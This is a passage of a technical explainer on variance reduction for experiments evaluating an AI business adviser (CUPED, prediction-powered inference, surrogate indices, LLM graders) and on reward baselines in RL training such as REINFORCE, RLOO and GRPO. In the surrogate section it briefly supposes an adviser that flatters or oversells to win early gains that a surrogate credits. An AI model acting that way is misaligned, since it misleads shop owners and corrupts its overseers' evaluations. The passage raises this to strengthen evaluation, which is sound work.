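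Results for individual metrics varied widely around that average. For some metrics, the model's confidence interval was at most half as wide as the one from simple adjustment. For others the model hardly helped, and for one metric a version of it did substantially worse than simple adjustment. Guo and colleagues used standard models with little tuning, so a company that put more work into them might do better.

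The chain could also train the model entirely on old data, for example to predict last quarter's profits from earlier records, and then apply it to this quarter. It then doesn't need to split the data, just as when c comes from older data, and it can use one model for many experiments. The predictions get worse if the relationship between earlier records and later profits changes.

Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, extend these methods to switchback experiments, which switch a whole area back and forth between two versions of a service. They predict outcomes from several earlier periods, the hour of the day and the area. They also derive a formula for the most that any covariate adjustment could achieve in such an experiment. Adjustment is limited for the shops too, because nobody can foresee regional demand or luck. Even a perfect model of the pre-experiment records would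 remove no more than 49% of the variance.

### Variables that the advice can change

To get past that limit, an analyst needs data collected during the experiment. Such data often predicts the outcome much better than earlier data, but it may have been affected by the advice.

Adjusting for customer visits during the trial can remove part of a promotion's effect, even if visits explain much of the variation in profit. Suppose visits have a standard deviation of 400 across shops, and each extra visit goes with $30 more profit. With profit in thousands of dollars, visits then account for (0.03 × 400)² = 144 of the variance of 400. But suppose promotion A works mainly by attracting more customers. The A shops get 50 more visits on average, which produces $1,500 of A's $2,000 advantage. Adjusting for visits subtracts 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 from the difference, so the estimates centre on 0.5 instead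 of 2.

The result looks more precise than the correct one. With 1,600 shops in each group, the standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.57. A typical 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 1.6, so the head office would conclude that the promotions might well be equally good.

In Lin and Crespo's general formula, the bias of a linear adjustment is minus the coefficient times the treatment's effect on the covariate's mean, so there is no bias if the treatment leaves that mean unchanged. They argue that many variables in online shops meet this condition, because a new button design, for instance, is unlikely to change how long people browse. These variables can also be measured for new users, who have no history for CUPED to use.

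They tested the idea on 29 experiments at the online marketplace Etsy, where the outcome was whether a customer bought something. They started with a CUPAC model that used 117 pre-experiment variables. They then found 23 variables recorded during the experiments that did not differ detectably between treatment and control groups. Adding these raised the correlation between predicted and actual purchases by 0.02 to more than 0.14, depending on the experiment, and further reduced the variance of the estimated effects.

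These results show that the estimates became more precise, but they can't show that they stayed unbiased, because nobody knows the true effects of the 29 changes. The selection test also doesn't fully check the condition, because it compares ranks and could miss a difference in means caused by a few very active customers.

Small differences are hard to detect with any test. If promotion A brought only 20 extra visits instead of 50, adjusting for visits would still remove 0.6 from the estimated effect, nearly a third of it. With 1,600 shops in each group, a conventional test would fail to detect the difference in visits about 70% of the time. Lin and Crespo accept that passing such a test proves little, and advise combining it with knowledge of the product. They also suggest using equivalence tests, so that a variable is included only if the data shows that any difference is smaller than a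 stated limit. When in doubt, they recommend leaving a variable out, because losing some precision is better than biasing the estimate.

That advice is especially important for an AI adviser, whose purpose is to change what people do. The recommendation could affect the hours an owner works, the stock they order and the number of questions they ask the adviser. Regional demand is safer to adjust for, since one shop's promotion hardly affects it.

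### Leaving out people who ignored the advice

A similar bias arises when shops are chosen for comparison based on what their owners did after the assignment. Suppose 20% of the owners told to run promotion A run B instead because they expect a bad quarter. Under B, owners like these earn 92 on average and the rest earn 102, for an overall average of 100. Promotion A adds 2 to the earnings of any shop that runs it.

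Dropping the owners who ignored the advice, and so never tried promotion A, makes the effect look twice its true size. The remaining A shops average 104, against 100 for the B group, so the effect appears to be 4. The B group contains just as many pessimistic owners, but they ran B as instructed, so nobody can tell which ones to drop. Adjusting for last quarter's profit would help only as far as that profit indicates which owners expect trouble.

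Comparing all shops according to what the adviser recommended gives 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 92 = 101.6 for A, and a difference of 1.6. This difference is the effect of recommending A when some owners won't listen, which is usually the right quantity for judging an adviser. Statisticians call this comparison an intention-to-treat analysis. Freedman recommends reporting it before any regression, and says that regrouping subjects by the treatment they actually received, or dropping those who switched, requires special justification.

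Some selection is harmless. If every owner gets the same notification and has to open it to learn which promotion to run, the analyst can safely restrict the comparison to owners who opened it. Owners decided whether to open it before they saw the recommendation, so the recommendation can't have influenced that decision.

### Trying covariates until one works

Even a valid covariate can mislead if the analyst chooses it after seeing how it changes the result. Suppose the two promotions are equally good, and an analyst calculates both the plain difference and the CUPED difference, then reports whichever is significant. The two estimates have a correlation of only 0.71, so one can be significant when the other is not, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%. Each additional covariate or measurement period the analyst tries raises it further.

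Lin rejects most of the case against adjustment but considers this danger and the transparency of a plain comparison the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates. An unadjusted difference is the "hands above the table" estimate because it gives researchers nothing to tune. Freedman wants researchers to report how well balanced the groups were, then the simple comparison, and only then any regression, and to explain why if the answers differ.

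In the experiment with 816 shops per group, the plain difference of 1.2 is not significant but the adjusted difference of 2.0 is, so a sceptical reader could suspect that the analyst searched for an adjustment that gave a significant result. The analyst can address this by writing down the covariate, the period and the formula before the quarter's profits arrive. Old data can guide the choice, since a covariate that predicted profits well in earlier quarters will probably do so again. With a machine-learned predictor, the analyst also has to fix the input variables and training settings in advance, because changing them until the effect becomes significant is the same kind of search, only harder for a reader to notice.

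## Using a predicted outcome before the real one arrives

Adjusting for earlier records leaves at least half the variance in a shop's profit. An analyst who has a forecast for each shop can reduce the noise further in two ways. Substitution uses the forecast instead of the outcome, which keeps luck out of the data and gives an answer before the quarter ends. Correction keeps the real outcomes and uses forecasts for many more shops to make their average more precise. Substitution removes far more noise, but it does not check whether the forecasts are right.

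### Splitting a yes/no outcome into forecast and luck

Let Y be 1 if a shop meets its sales target and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the shop's true chance of meeting the target, given everything anyone could know in advance. Across all shops, Y and p have the same mean, m, so the variance of Y is m(1 − m), or m − m².

The variance of p is the average of p² minus m². For a shop with chance p, luck contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of that over all shops is m minus the average of p². When these two variances are added, the average of p² cancels and m − m² remains. Writing E for the average over shops,

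Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much shops differ in ways a perfect forecast would capture, and E[p(1 − p)] is luck.

Suppose half the shops have a 0.4 chance of meeting the target and half have a 0.6 chance. The mean is 0.5, so Var(Y) is 0.25. Each shop's p is 0.1 away from the mean, so Var(p) is 0.01, and the other 0.24 is due to luck. Replacing each outcome with the shop's true chance cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.01. By Lehr's rule, an experiment would then need 64 shops in each group instead of 1,600 to detect a rise of 0.05 in the chance of meeting the target.

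### A forecast that favours the advised shops

In practice nobody knows the true chances. Suppose the advice does nothing, so that shops with and without it meet their targets half the time, but the predictor gives the advised shops an average chance of 0.55. It might have been trained on older data in which the more ambitious owners sought advice. Substituting predictions for outcomes then produces an estimated gain of 0.05, as large as the effect the study was designed to detect. This false gain would be statistically significant in about 80% of studies with 64 shops in each group, and in nearly all studies with 1,600.

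If the predictor were 0.05 too optimistic about every shop, the error would cancel when the groups were compared. The comparison is biased only if the errors differ between the groups, so a predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use. The errors can easily differ if the predictor's inputs include the advice, because a persuasive plan may raise the predicted chance without raising the real one. The simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues also substitutes a prediction for the real outcome, so it helps that their simulator can work without the chat.

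Checking for such a difference takes almost as much data as substitution was meant to save. The analyst has to compare the average error (outcome minus forecast) in the two groups. Even with perfect probabilities, that error has a variance of 0.24, so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 × 0.24 / 0.05², or 1,536 shops in each group. The check is worth doing mainly when the same predictor will be used in many later studies and its errors are likely to stay the same.

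### Correcting the forecasts with real outcomes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use forecasts without trusting them:

estimate = average forecast over many cases + average of (outcome − forecast) over the cases with known outcomes

Suppose the forecasts for 10,000 shops average 0.550. In a separate random sample of 500 shops, the forecasts average 0.554, but 252 of the shops (0.504) met their target. The average error is −0.050, so the estimate is 0.550 − 0.050 = 0.500. This corrects for the forecasts being too high on average and for the sampled shops having slightly higher forecasts than the rest.

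This is a control variate with c fixed at 1, where the forecast is the control and its mean is computed from the 10,000 shops. Survey statisticians have long called it the difference estimator. It is unbiased however bad the predictor is, as long as nobody trained the predictor on these 500 outcomes and the 500 shops come from the same population as the 10,000. The second condition can fail if the analyst uses whichever results arrive first, since shops that close their books quickly may also be better run. In an experiment, the analyst has to correct each group with its own outcomes, because an average error pooled over both groups would cancel in the comparison and leave the invented 0.05 in place.

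The variance of the estimate is the variance of the errors divided by 500, plus the variance of the forecasts divided by 10,000. With perfect probabilities that is 0.24 / 500 + 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000481. The 500 outcomes alone would give 0.25 / 500 = 0.000500.

| Data used | Variance | Standard error | Bias if every forecast is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 outcomes | 0.000500 | 0.0224 | 0 |
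| 500 outcomes and 10,000 forecasts | 0.000481 | 0.0219 | 0 |
| 10,000 forecasts | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.05 |

Ten thousand perfect forecasts therefore help only about as much as 20 extra outcomes, because each of the 500 errors still contains the luck of a real shop, and that luck makes up 96% of the variance. No forecast can anticipate this luck, so the only way to remove it is to leave out the real outcomes, which makes the result only as accurate as the forecast.

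Correction helps more when the outcome is easier to predict. A profit forecast based on last quarter's figures accounts for 196 of the 400 units of variance in profit, so with the same numbers of shops, the variance of the average falls from 0.80 to 0.43.

Poor forecasts can increase the variance. If the predictor guessed yes or no at random, correction would double it to about 0.001. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the forecasts a tuned weight, which plays the same role as c. Its claim that the resulting intervals always improve on those from the real outcomes alone is too strong for small samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed outcomes, estimating the weight adds noise. As a result, forecasts unrelated to the outcome always make the estimate worse, and useful ones improve it only above a minimum number of real outcomes.

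### Outcomes that take years

If the head office cares about a shop's profits over the next decade, there are no real outcomes yet to correct the predictions with. Researchers then use surrogates, short-term results that stand in for the long-term one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one forecast. The analyst fits a model that predicts the long-term result from the short-term ones, using older records that contain both. The analyst then applies the model to every shop in the new experiment and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

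For this to give the right answer, three things have to be true:

- **Unconfoundedness:** no confounding remains after adjusting for recorded covariates, which a coin toss guarantees.
- **Surrogacy:** among shops with the same short-term results and covariates, knowing which promotion a shop ran would not help to predict its long-term result.
- **Comparability:** the link between short-term and long-term results is the same in the older records as in the experiment.

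Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend because it can fail in two ways. First, the advice may affect the long-term outcome through something nobody measured. A discount, for example, may raise sales now but teach customers to wait for the next one. Second, a hidden trait may affect both the short-term and long-term results. Owners with more free time may sell more this quarter and also stay in business longer, so older records exaggerate how much raising this quarter's sales helps a business survive. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this second failure can happen even when the whole effect passes through the surrogates. The estimate can even have the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

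Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, had already shown that it raised employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). They set aside the long-term results and tried to recover that figure from the early quarters, using data on 13,725 people at three other sites as the older records.

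| Quarters of early data | Early employment effect, taken as it stands | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |

*Effects in percentage points, standard errors in brackets.*

Using six quarters of results gave an estimate close to the nine-year estimate of 6.4, with half the standard error. Using only one quarter gave the smallest standard error but the least accurate estimate, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.7. The interval is narrow because first-quarter results predict little of what happens over nine years, so the predictions hardly vary from person to person. The estimate is far too low because surrogacy failed. Among people with the same first-quarter results and background, those in the programme still went on to have employment 5.2 points higher.

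That failure could be detected only because the nine-year results existed. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the experiment and the older records alone. Without the surrogacy assumption, their six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. They therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies, so that many users could benefit from each check.

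The method has done worse in other tests. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine development trials that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. Standard errors were on average 52% of those from the real outcomes, but the method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which is as large as the average effect that Otis and colleagues estimated for the AI adviser in Kenya. The bias was no smaller where the model predicted the long-term outcome well. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating such estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but this is risky because hidden traits like the owners' free time push the estimate upwards.

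Companies that run thousands of experiments worry less about this, because they mostly need to know whether to launch a change, and the sign of the effect is often enough for that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. It was often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-term version of the outcome itself.

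The exceptions are worrying for anyone judging advice because many involve quality. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell 0.5% in the first three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. An adviser that flatters or oversells could well produce the same pattern as clickbait, and a surrogate learned from honest advisers would then credit that adviser for the early gains. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a surrogate can't be validated without at least some long-run experiments.

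Once some long-term outcomes have come in, surrogates no longer need to stand in for them. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, Kallus and Mao (2020) combine the few real outcomes available with plentiful surrogate data to estimate treatment effects more precisely, without relying on the surrogacy assumption.

### Evaluating language models

In one common case, the predicted probability is exact. A language model answers a multiple-choice question by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score instead of marking the drawn answer right or wrong. The model draws its answer using that probability, so the probability equals the expected score. If the probability p is spread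 evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Var(p) is 1/12 and the random draw adds 1/6, so scoring with p removes two-thirds of the variance.

Using the model's predicted probability of the correct answer as the score works only if the model answers immediately. When the model reasons first, the evaluator can average several answers to each question, and in Miller's example four answers halve the variance. Miller warns against making the model's sampling less random, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variance between questions. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to longer texts by averaging over the possible next tokens at every step. The estimates stay unbiased, and the median reduction in variance was 36% for estimates of the chance that a detector recognises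 a watermarked text.

Open-ended answers need a grader, and developers often use another language model because human grading is slow. Treating its marks as the truth substitutes an imperfect prediction for the real outcome. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's marks put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9, because the grader scored Gemma too low and Qwen too high.

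Fiedler then tried two corrections based on answers with known marks. The Rogan–Gladen method adjusts the result using the grader's error rates, but applying one set of rates to both models made the estimate worse, at −33.0 points. PPI++ with separate labelled answers for each model gave an estimate of 14.9 points, which had the right sign but was too high, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true value. The grader was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In such a case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most pleasing answer.

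With a decent grader, the choice between the methods is clearer. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for right/wrong marks, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that no method can improve on PPI++ with the best weight without further assumptions. Correction helps more here than it does for the shops, because the answer is already right or wrong when the grader reads it, and a good grader can predict the human mark far better than anyone can predict a shop's next quarter.

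## Choosing a baseline when training on rewards

When a model trains on outcomes, each recommendation is scored with a number called a reward, such as a shop's profit for the quarter. The training procedure uses these rewards to update the model's policy. To reduce noise in the updates, it can first subtract a reference reward, called the baseline, from each reward. The baseline is again a control variate, used here to help improve a policy rather than estimate a mean.

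### From a reward to an update

Suppose the policy recommends A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. A number θ, called a logit, determines p through the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), so raising θ makes A more likely. Training requires the gradient, which is the rate at which expected profit changes with θ.

Write π(a) for the probability of action a (here A or B) and r(a) for its mean profit. Expected profit is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over the actions. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so, with a prime for the derivative with respect to θ,

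gradient = sum of π′(a) × r(a)

The derivative of p is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, so the gradient is 0.25 × 102 − 0.25 × 100 = 0.5.

A developer can't calculate this directly, because nobody knows the two means. But π′(a) equals π(a) × (log π(a))′, which turns the sum into an average over actions drawn from the policy itself:

gradient = average of reward × (log π(a))′

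One recommendation and its reward therefore give an unbiased estimate. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Statisticians call the factor (log π(a))′ the score. In the example, the score is 1 − p after A and −p after B, which is 0.5 and −0.5 when p = 0.5. An A shop that earns 102 gives an estimate of 51, and a B shop that earns 100 gives −50. The average of these estimates gets reliably close to 0.5 only after a great many shops.

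### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

With a baseline b, the estimate becomes

(reward − b) × score

On average, the subtracted part equals b times the sum over actions of π(a) × (log π(a))′, which is b times the sum of π′(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to θ add up to zero. The average gradient is therefore the same for every b.

The proof takes b outside the sum, so b must not depend on which action the policy draws. It may depend on anything known about the shop beforehand, and it may even be random. In control-variate terms, the score is the control, with a known mean of zero, and b corresponds to c. A poor choice of b therefore adds noise but no bias.

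For the shops, the squared score is always 0.25, so the variance of one estimate is 0.25 times the average of (profit − b)², minus the squared gradient of 0.25.

| Baseline | Variance of one estimate | Chance that the average of 400 estimates favours A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,650 | 58% |
| 101 for every shop | 100 | 84% |
| Predicted from each shop's last quarter | 51 | 92% |

Without a baseline, nearly every update makes the policy more likely to repeat the promotion it has just tried, because profits are almost never negative. The policy moves towards A only because the updates towards A are 2% larger. If we subtract a baseline of 101, a profit of 90 at a B shop makes the policy less likely to recommend B. The baseline in the last row is 101 + 0.7 × (last quarter's profit − its average), which removes 196 from the variance in profit, the same amount as CUPED. Including regional demand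 could remove more, but a baseline that uses information from after the recommendation needs extra care.

### The least noisy baseline

The average reward is the usual choice, but it does not generally minimise the variance. The part of the variance that depends on b is the average of score² × (reward − b)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

best b = average of (score² × reward) / average of score²

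This is an average reward, weighted by how strongly each action moves the policy. With many parameters, the squared length of the score vector replaces score².

At p = 0.5, both promotions have the same squared score, so the best baseline is the plain average of 101. The best baseline can be far from the average reward when the actions are not equally likely. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and has one logit that controls the choice. The score is 0.1 for the right answer and −0.9 for the wrong one, and the true gradient is 0.09.

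| Baseline | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (average reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (best) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Here the average reward makes the estimate 64 times noisier than using no baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) is therefore wrong to call the average reward the optimal baseline without qualification. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a heuristic that developers use because finding the length of the score vector requires a lot of computation.

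The choice of baseline matters much less when luck affects profits. If the shop policy recommended A 90% of the time, the variance would be 36.0 with the best baseline, 100.2, and 36.2 with the average profit, 101.8. Nearly all the noise comes from the shops' luck, which subtracting either constant doesn't remove.

### Running averages, value models and groups

A running average of past rewards takes almost no computation, and it is independent of the current action because it contains only earlier rewards. But it gives every prompt the same baseline, so an answer can look good or bad because the question was easy or hard rather than because of what the model did.

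A value model, or critic, is a network that predicts the reward for each prompt and often for each stage of an answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have long used for RLHF, trains a critic alongside the policy. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, estimate that using one roughly doubles the memory and optimisation work.

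Training a value model can be worthwhile when a reward follows a long series of actions. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, which uses a value model, with several methods that don't, on five standard control problems such as balancing a pole and making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO clearly did better on all of them except the pole, where its score often reached the maximum and then collapsed. PPO also updated after shorter stretches of experience and gave less weight to distant rewards, so the value model may not explain all of its advantage.

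Sampling several answers to the same prompt provides a baseline without an extra network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) sets each answer's baseline to the average reward of the other answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became the standard method for training reasoning models, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

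A small group gives a noisy baseline. With G answers, leaving one out multiplies the reward variance that remains within a prompt by 1 + 1/(G − 1), which is 2 for pairs and 1.14 for groups of eight. Larger groups have a cost too, since a fixed budget of answers then covers fewer prompts. Choi and colleagues show that for N answers in total, with m per prompt, the variance of the gradient is

(W + m × B) / N

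W is the variation within prompts and B is the variation between them. If the baseline were equally good however many answers each prompt received, sampling one answer to each of N prompts would give the least noisy gradients. In the reported tests, eight answers per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients than one, especially when the prompts came from several subjects.

When feedback comes from real outcomes, a developer usually can't compare a group of attempts at the same task. A model can attempt a mathematics problem eight times, but a shop can run only one promotion in a quarter. The developer could group similar shops instead, but their differences would add noise to the baseline, so a prediction from each shop's earlier records is the more natural choice.

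### Baselines that borrow from other prompts or earlier rounds

Zeng and colleagues combine an accurate but noisy average for one prompt with a stable but less relevant average for the whole batch. Their shrinkage baseline is

(1 − λ) × mean of the other answers to this prompt + λ × mean for the other prompts

The best λ is close to v / (v + s), where v is the variance in the prompt's own average due to having few answers, and s is the variance of true success rates across prompts. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, s is 1/12. With four answers per prompt, v averages 1/18, so λ is 0.4. With two answers, v averages 1/6 and λ rises to 0.67. Zeng and colleagues leave the current answer out of every part of the baseline, including the estimate of λ, so the gradient stays unbiased even though the baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's true success rate.

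In four of the training runs, shrinkage reduced gradient variance by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% compared with RLOO. The gains in accuracy were smaller. A small model trained on school mathematics with shrinkage reached 55.2% accuracy with two answers per prompt, 57.3% with four and 58.9% with eight, each averaged over five runs. These scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points above the best alternative in each case.

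The same reasoning applies to a shop with only one or two quarters of records. Its own average is unreliable, so its baseline should be closer to the chain's average.

Xu and Ding instead keep a running estimate of each prompt's success rate, which lets them train on a single new answer. They compute the estimate from discounted counts of successes and failures. Suppose the counts are 6 and 2, so the baseline is 0.75. If the next answer fails, its reward of 0 minus the baseline is −0.75. The old counts are then multiplied by a factor such as 0.9 and the new failure is added, which gives 5.4 and 2.8, so the next baseline is 0.66. The factor is smaller when the policy has changed more since the prompt last came up. The baseline is independent of the new answer because it uses the estimate from before the update.

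This baseline removed nearly half the variance of the raw rewards in their test. It also lets each answer provide a training signal regardless of how the other answers in its group score. With a group-average baseline, the update is zero when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because every reward equals the average. For groups of eight answers and a success rate of 0.9, that happens 43% of the time. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in such groups rose from about 60% to more than 80%.

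On five mathematics competitions, the majority answer of 32 attempts was right 63.8% of the time with the tracker and 60.4% with GRPO. Single attempts were about equally accurate, at 56.0% with the tracker and 55.7% with GRPO. The method also samples uncertain prompts more often and scales rewards differently, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the baseline.

Xu and Ding also simulated starting 48 attempts and training on the first 24 to finish, which gave a 4.35-fold speed-up. However, dropping the slow attempts favours quick strategies whether or not they work better, because an attempt's speed depends on the strategy the model used.

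Choi and colleagues sample two answers per prompt and use a linear regression on the policy's internal states during one answer to predict the baseline for the other. This adds little computation because the policy has already produced those states. Across 17 benchmarks, one model averaged 58.1 with this method, 56.4 with RLOO, also with two answers per prompt, and 56.8 with a strong GRPO variant that used eight. Another model averaged 49.9, 48.3 and 48.0, respectively. On a narrower mathematics test, the method scored 50.1 and PPO with a full critic scored 49.3.

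The table below compares the options for right/wrong rewards when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The noise column gives the average squared difference between reward and baseline, and this measure ignores differences in the score. No baseline that is independent of the answer can reduce the noise below 0.17.

| Baseline | Extra cost | Noise | Bias in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
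| None | None | 0.50 | None |
| Running average | One stored number | 0.25 | None |
| Accurate value model | Often a second large network | 0.17 | None, unless it replaces later rewards |
| Mean of the other answers | Several answers per prompt | 0.33 with 2, 0.22 with 4, 0.19 with 8 | None |
| Mean of the whole group | Several answers per prompt | As above, after rescaling | A constant factor; more if standardised |
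| Shrinkage | Several answers per prompt | 0.22 with 2, 0.20 with 4, 0.19 with 8 | None |
| Tracker for each prompt | One stored estimate per prompt and repeated visits | About 0.18 if the policy changes slowly | None if updated afterwards |

With only two answers per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline is noisier than one running average for everything.

### When the baseline contains the answer's own reward

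GRPO's group average includes the reward of the answer that it judges, which breaks the independence condition. For a plain average this turns out to be harmless. If one of four answers succeeds, the group average is 0.25 and the successful answer is 0.75 above it. The average of the other three is 0, so RLOO would put the answer 1 above its baseline. In general,

reward − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (reward − mean of the others)

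Every update in this case is three-quarters of the size it should be. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, point out that slightly raising the learning rate, the number that scales each update, makes up for a constant factor like this.

The algebra does not extend to a learned predictor, which can remove the signal the policy should learn from, just as a model trained on an experiment's own results can remove the effect. When Choi and colleagues predicted each answer's baseline from that answer's own internal states, the score was 40.7, compared with 50.1 when the prediction came from a second answer to the same prompt. Using one answer per prompt instead of two doesn't explain the drop, because a version that used one answer and predicted the baseline from the prompt alone scored 47.5.

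### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline can legitimately differ between actions if the training procedure adds back what it has removed. Suppose the developer subtracts 102 from the profit of A shops and 100 from that of B shops. Both groups then average zero, and so does the estimated gradient. The missing part is the gradient of the expected baseline, which the developer can calculate exactly from the policy's probabilities:

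0.25 × (102 − 100) = 0.5

Adding the correction restores the right answer, even if the predictions are wrong. If the prediction for A were 104, the noisy part would average −0.5 and the correction would be 1.0, so the total would still be 0.5.

For the shops, an action-dependent baseline gives a variance of 100, the same as the constant 101, because the choice of promotion does not explain the remaining variation in profit. Action-dependent baselines could in principle do better in problems with many possible actions, and several papers in 2016–2018 reported that they did.

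Tucker and colleagues re-examined those reports in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They measured the separate sources of variance on the usual test problems and found that learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than an ordinary value model did. The earlier gains came from subtle differences between the published code and the methods described in the papers, and some of those differences introduced bias. An improved score is therefore weak evidence that a new baseline has reduced noise, unless the experimenters also measure the noise and hold the rest of the code fixed.

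### Returns cut short by a value model

Developers often also use value models to estimate rewards that have not arrived yet. Suppose the head office wants to maximise profit over a year. Waiting for the full year's profit adds three more quarters of luck to the feedback. The developer could instead use this quarter's profit plus the value model's prediction for the rest of the year. This is called bootstrapping.

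The model's errors can now change the estimated gradient. Suppose the promotions affect only the current quarter, but the model overestimates by 3 the future profits of shops that have just run B. A is really better by 2, but B looks better by 1, so the estimated gradient changes from 0.5 to −0.25. The same error in a prediction made before the recommendation would be harmless, because it could not differ between A and B.

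PPO usually balances bias against noise with generalized advantage estimation, which blends short and long returns using a setting λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the shrinkage weight). When λ is 0, the estimate relies on the value model after a single step, while setting λ to 1 uses all the observed rewards, which removes the value model's bias but keeps the noise. De Oliveira and colleagues used 0.95. The risk of bias is greatest when the value model is new or the policy has just changed, because the predictions are then for advice that the policy no longer gives.

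### Standardisation and the difficulty of prompts

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for binary rewards with success rate p. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) show in *When Right Meets Wrong* that a right answer's reward then becomes √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong answer's becomes −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Weight from standardisation, relative to a prompt at 0.5 |
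|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 5.0 |

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards amounts to dividing the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Training therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising another's from 50% to 54%.

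With real outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse the recommendation. Suppose a chain has equal numbers of large and small shops and must choose promotion A or B for all of them. In large shops, A is better by 2 and profits have a standard deviation of 20. In small shops, B is better by 1 and the standard deviation is 5. A is therefore better by 0.5 on average. If the developer standardises profits within each kind of shop, A's lead in large shops becomes 0.1 and B's lead in small shops becomes 0.2, so training moves towards B. The small shops count for more only because their profits depend less on luck. The same division can also make a model overconfident when it learns to state probabilities.

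Dropping groups whose answers all succeed or all fail has a similar effect. Some GRPO variants keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so replacing them divides a prompt's average update by its probability of producing a mixed group. With eight answers per group, this multiplies the prompt's weight by 1.8 at a success rate of 0.1 and by 13 at 0.01. Xu and Ding calculate that at a success rate of 0.1, it takes about ten answers on average to get both a success and a failure.

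It is less clear whether these biases do much damage. Wan and colleagues trained an agent that answers questions by searching the web, and RLOO outperformed GRPO. But removing GRPO's two normalisations, by standard deviation and by answer length, made no clear difference. They attribute RLOO's advantage to its use of answers from the current policy, whereas GRPO reuses answers from a slightly older one. GRPO reweights the old answers to account for the change, then limits the weights, which introduces another bias. Their questions had definite answers and they ran each method only three times, so the result is weak evidence about outcomes where the amount of luck differs between cases. A developer who wants the highest average profit has little reason to divide by each group's standard deviation.

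Reusing old answers also changes which baseline is best. Li and colleagues derive an approximate correction that adds twice the covariance between an answer's reward and the change in its log-probability to the group average. They report that this lowers gradient variance by 25–35%. Their method omits the division by the standard deviation, which worked badly with the correction.

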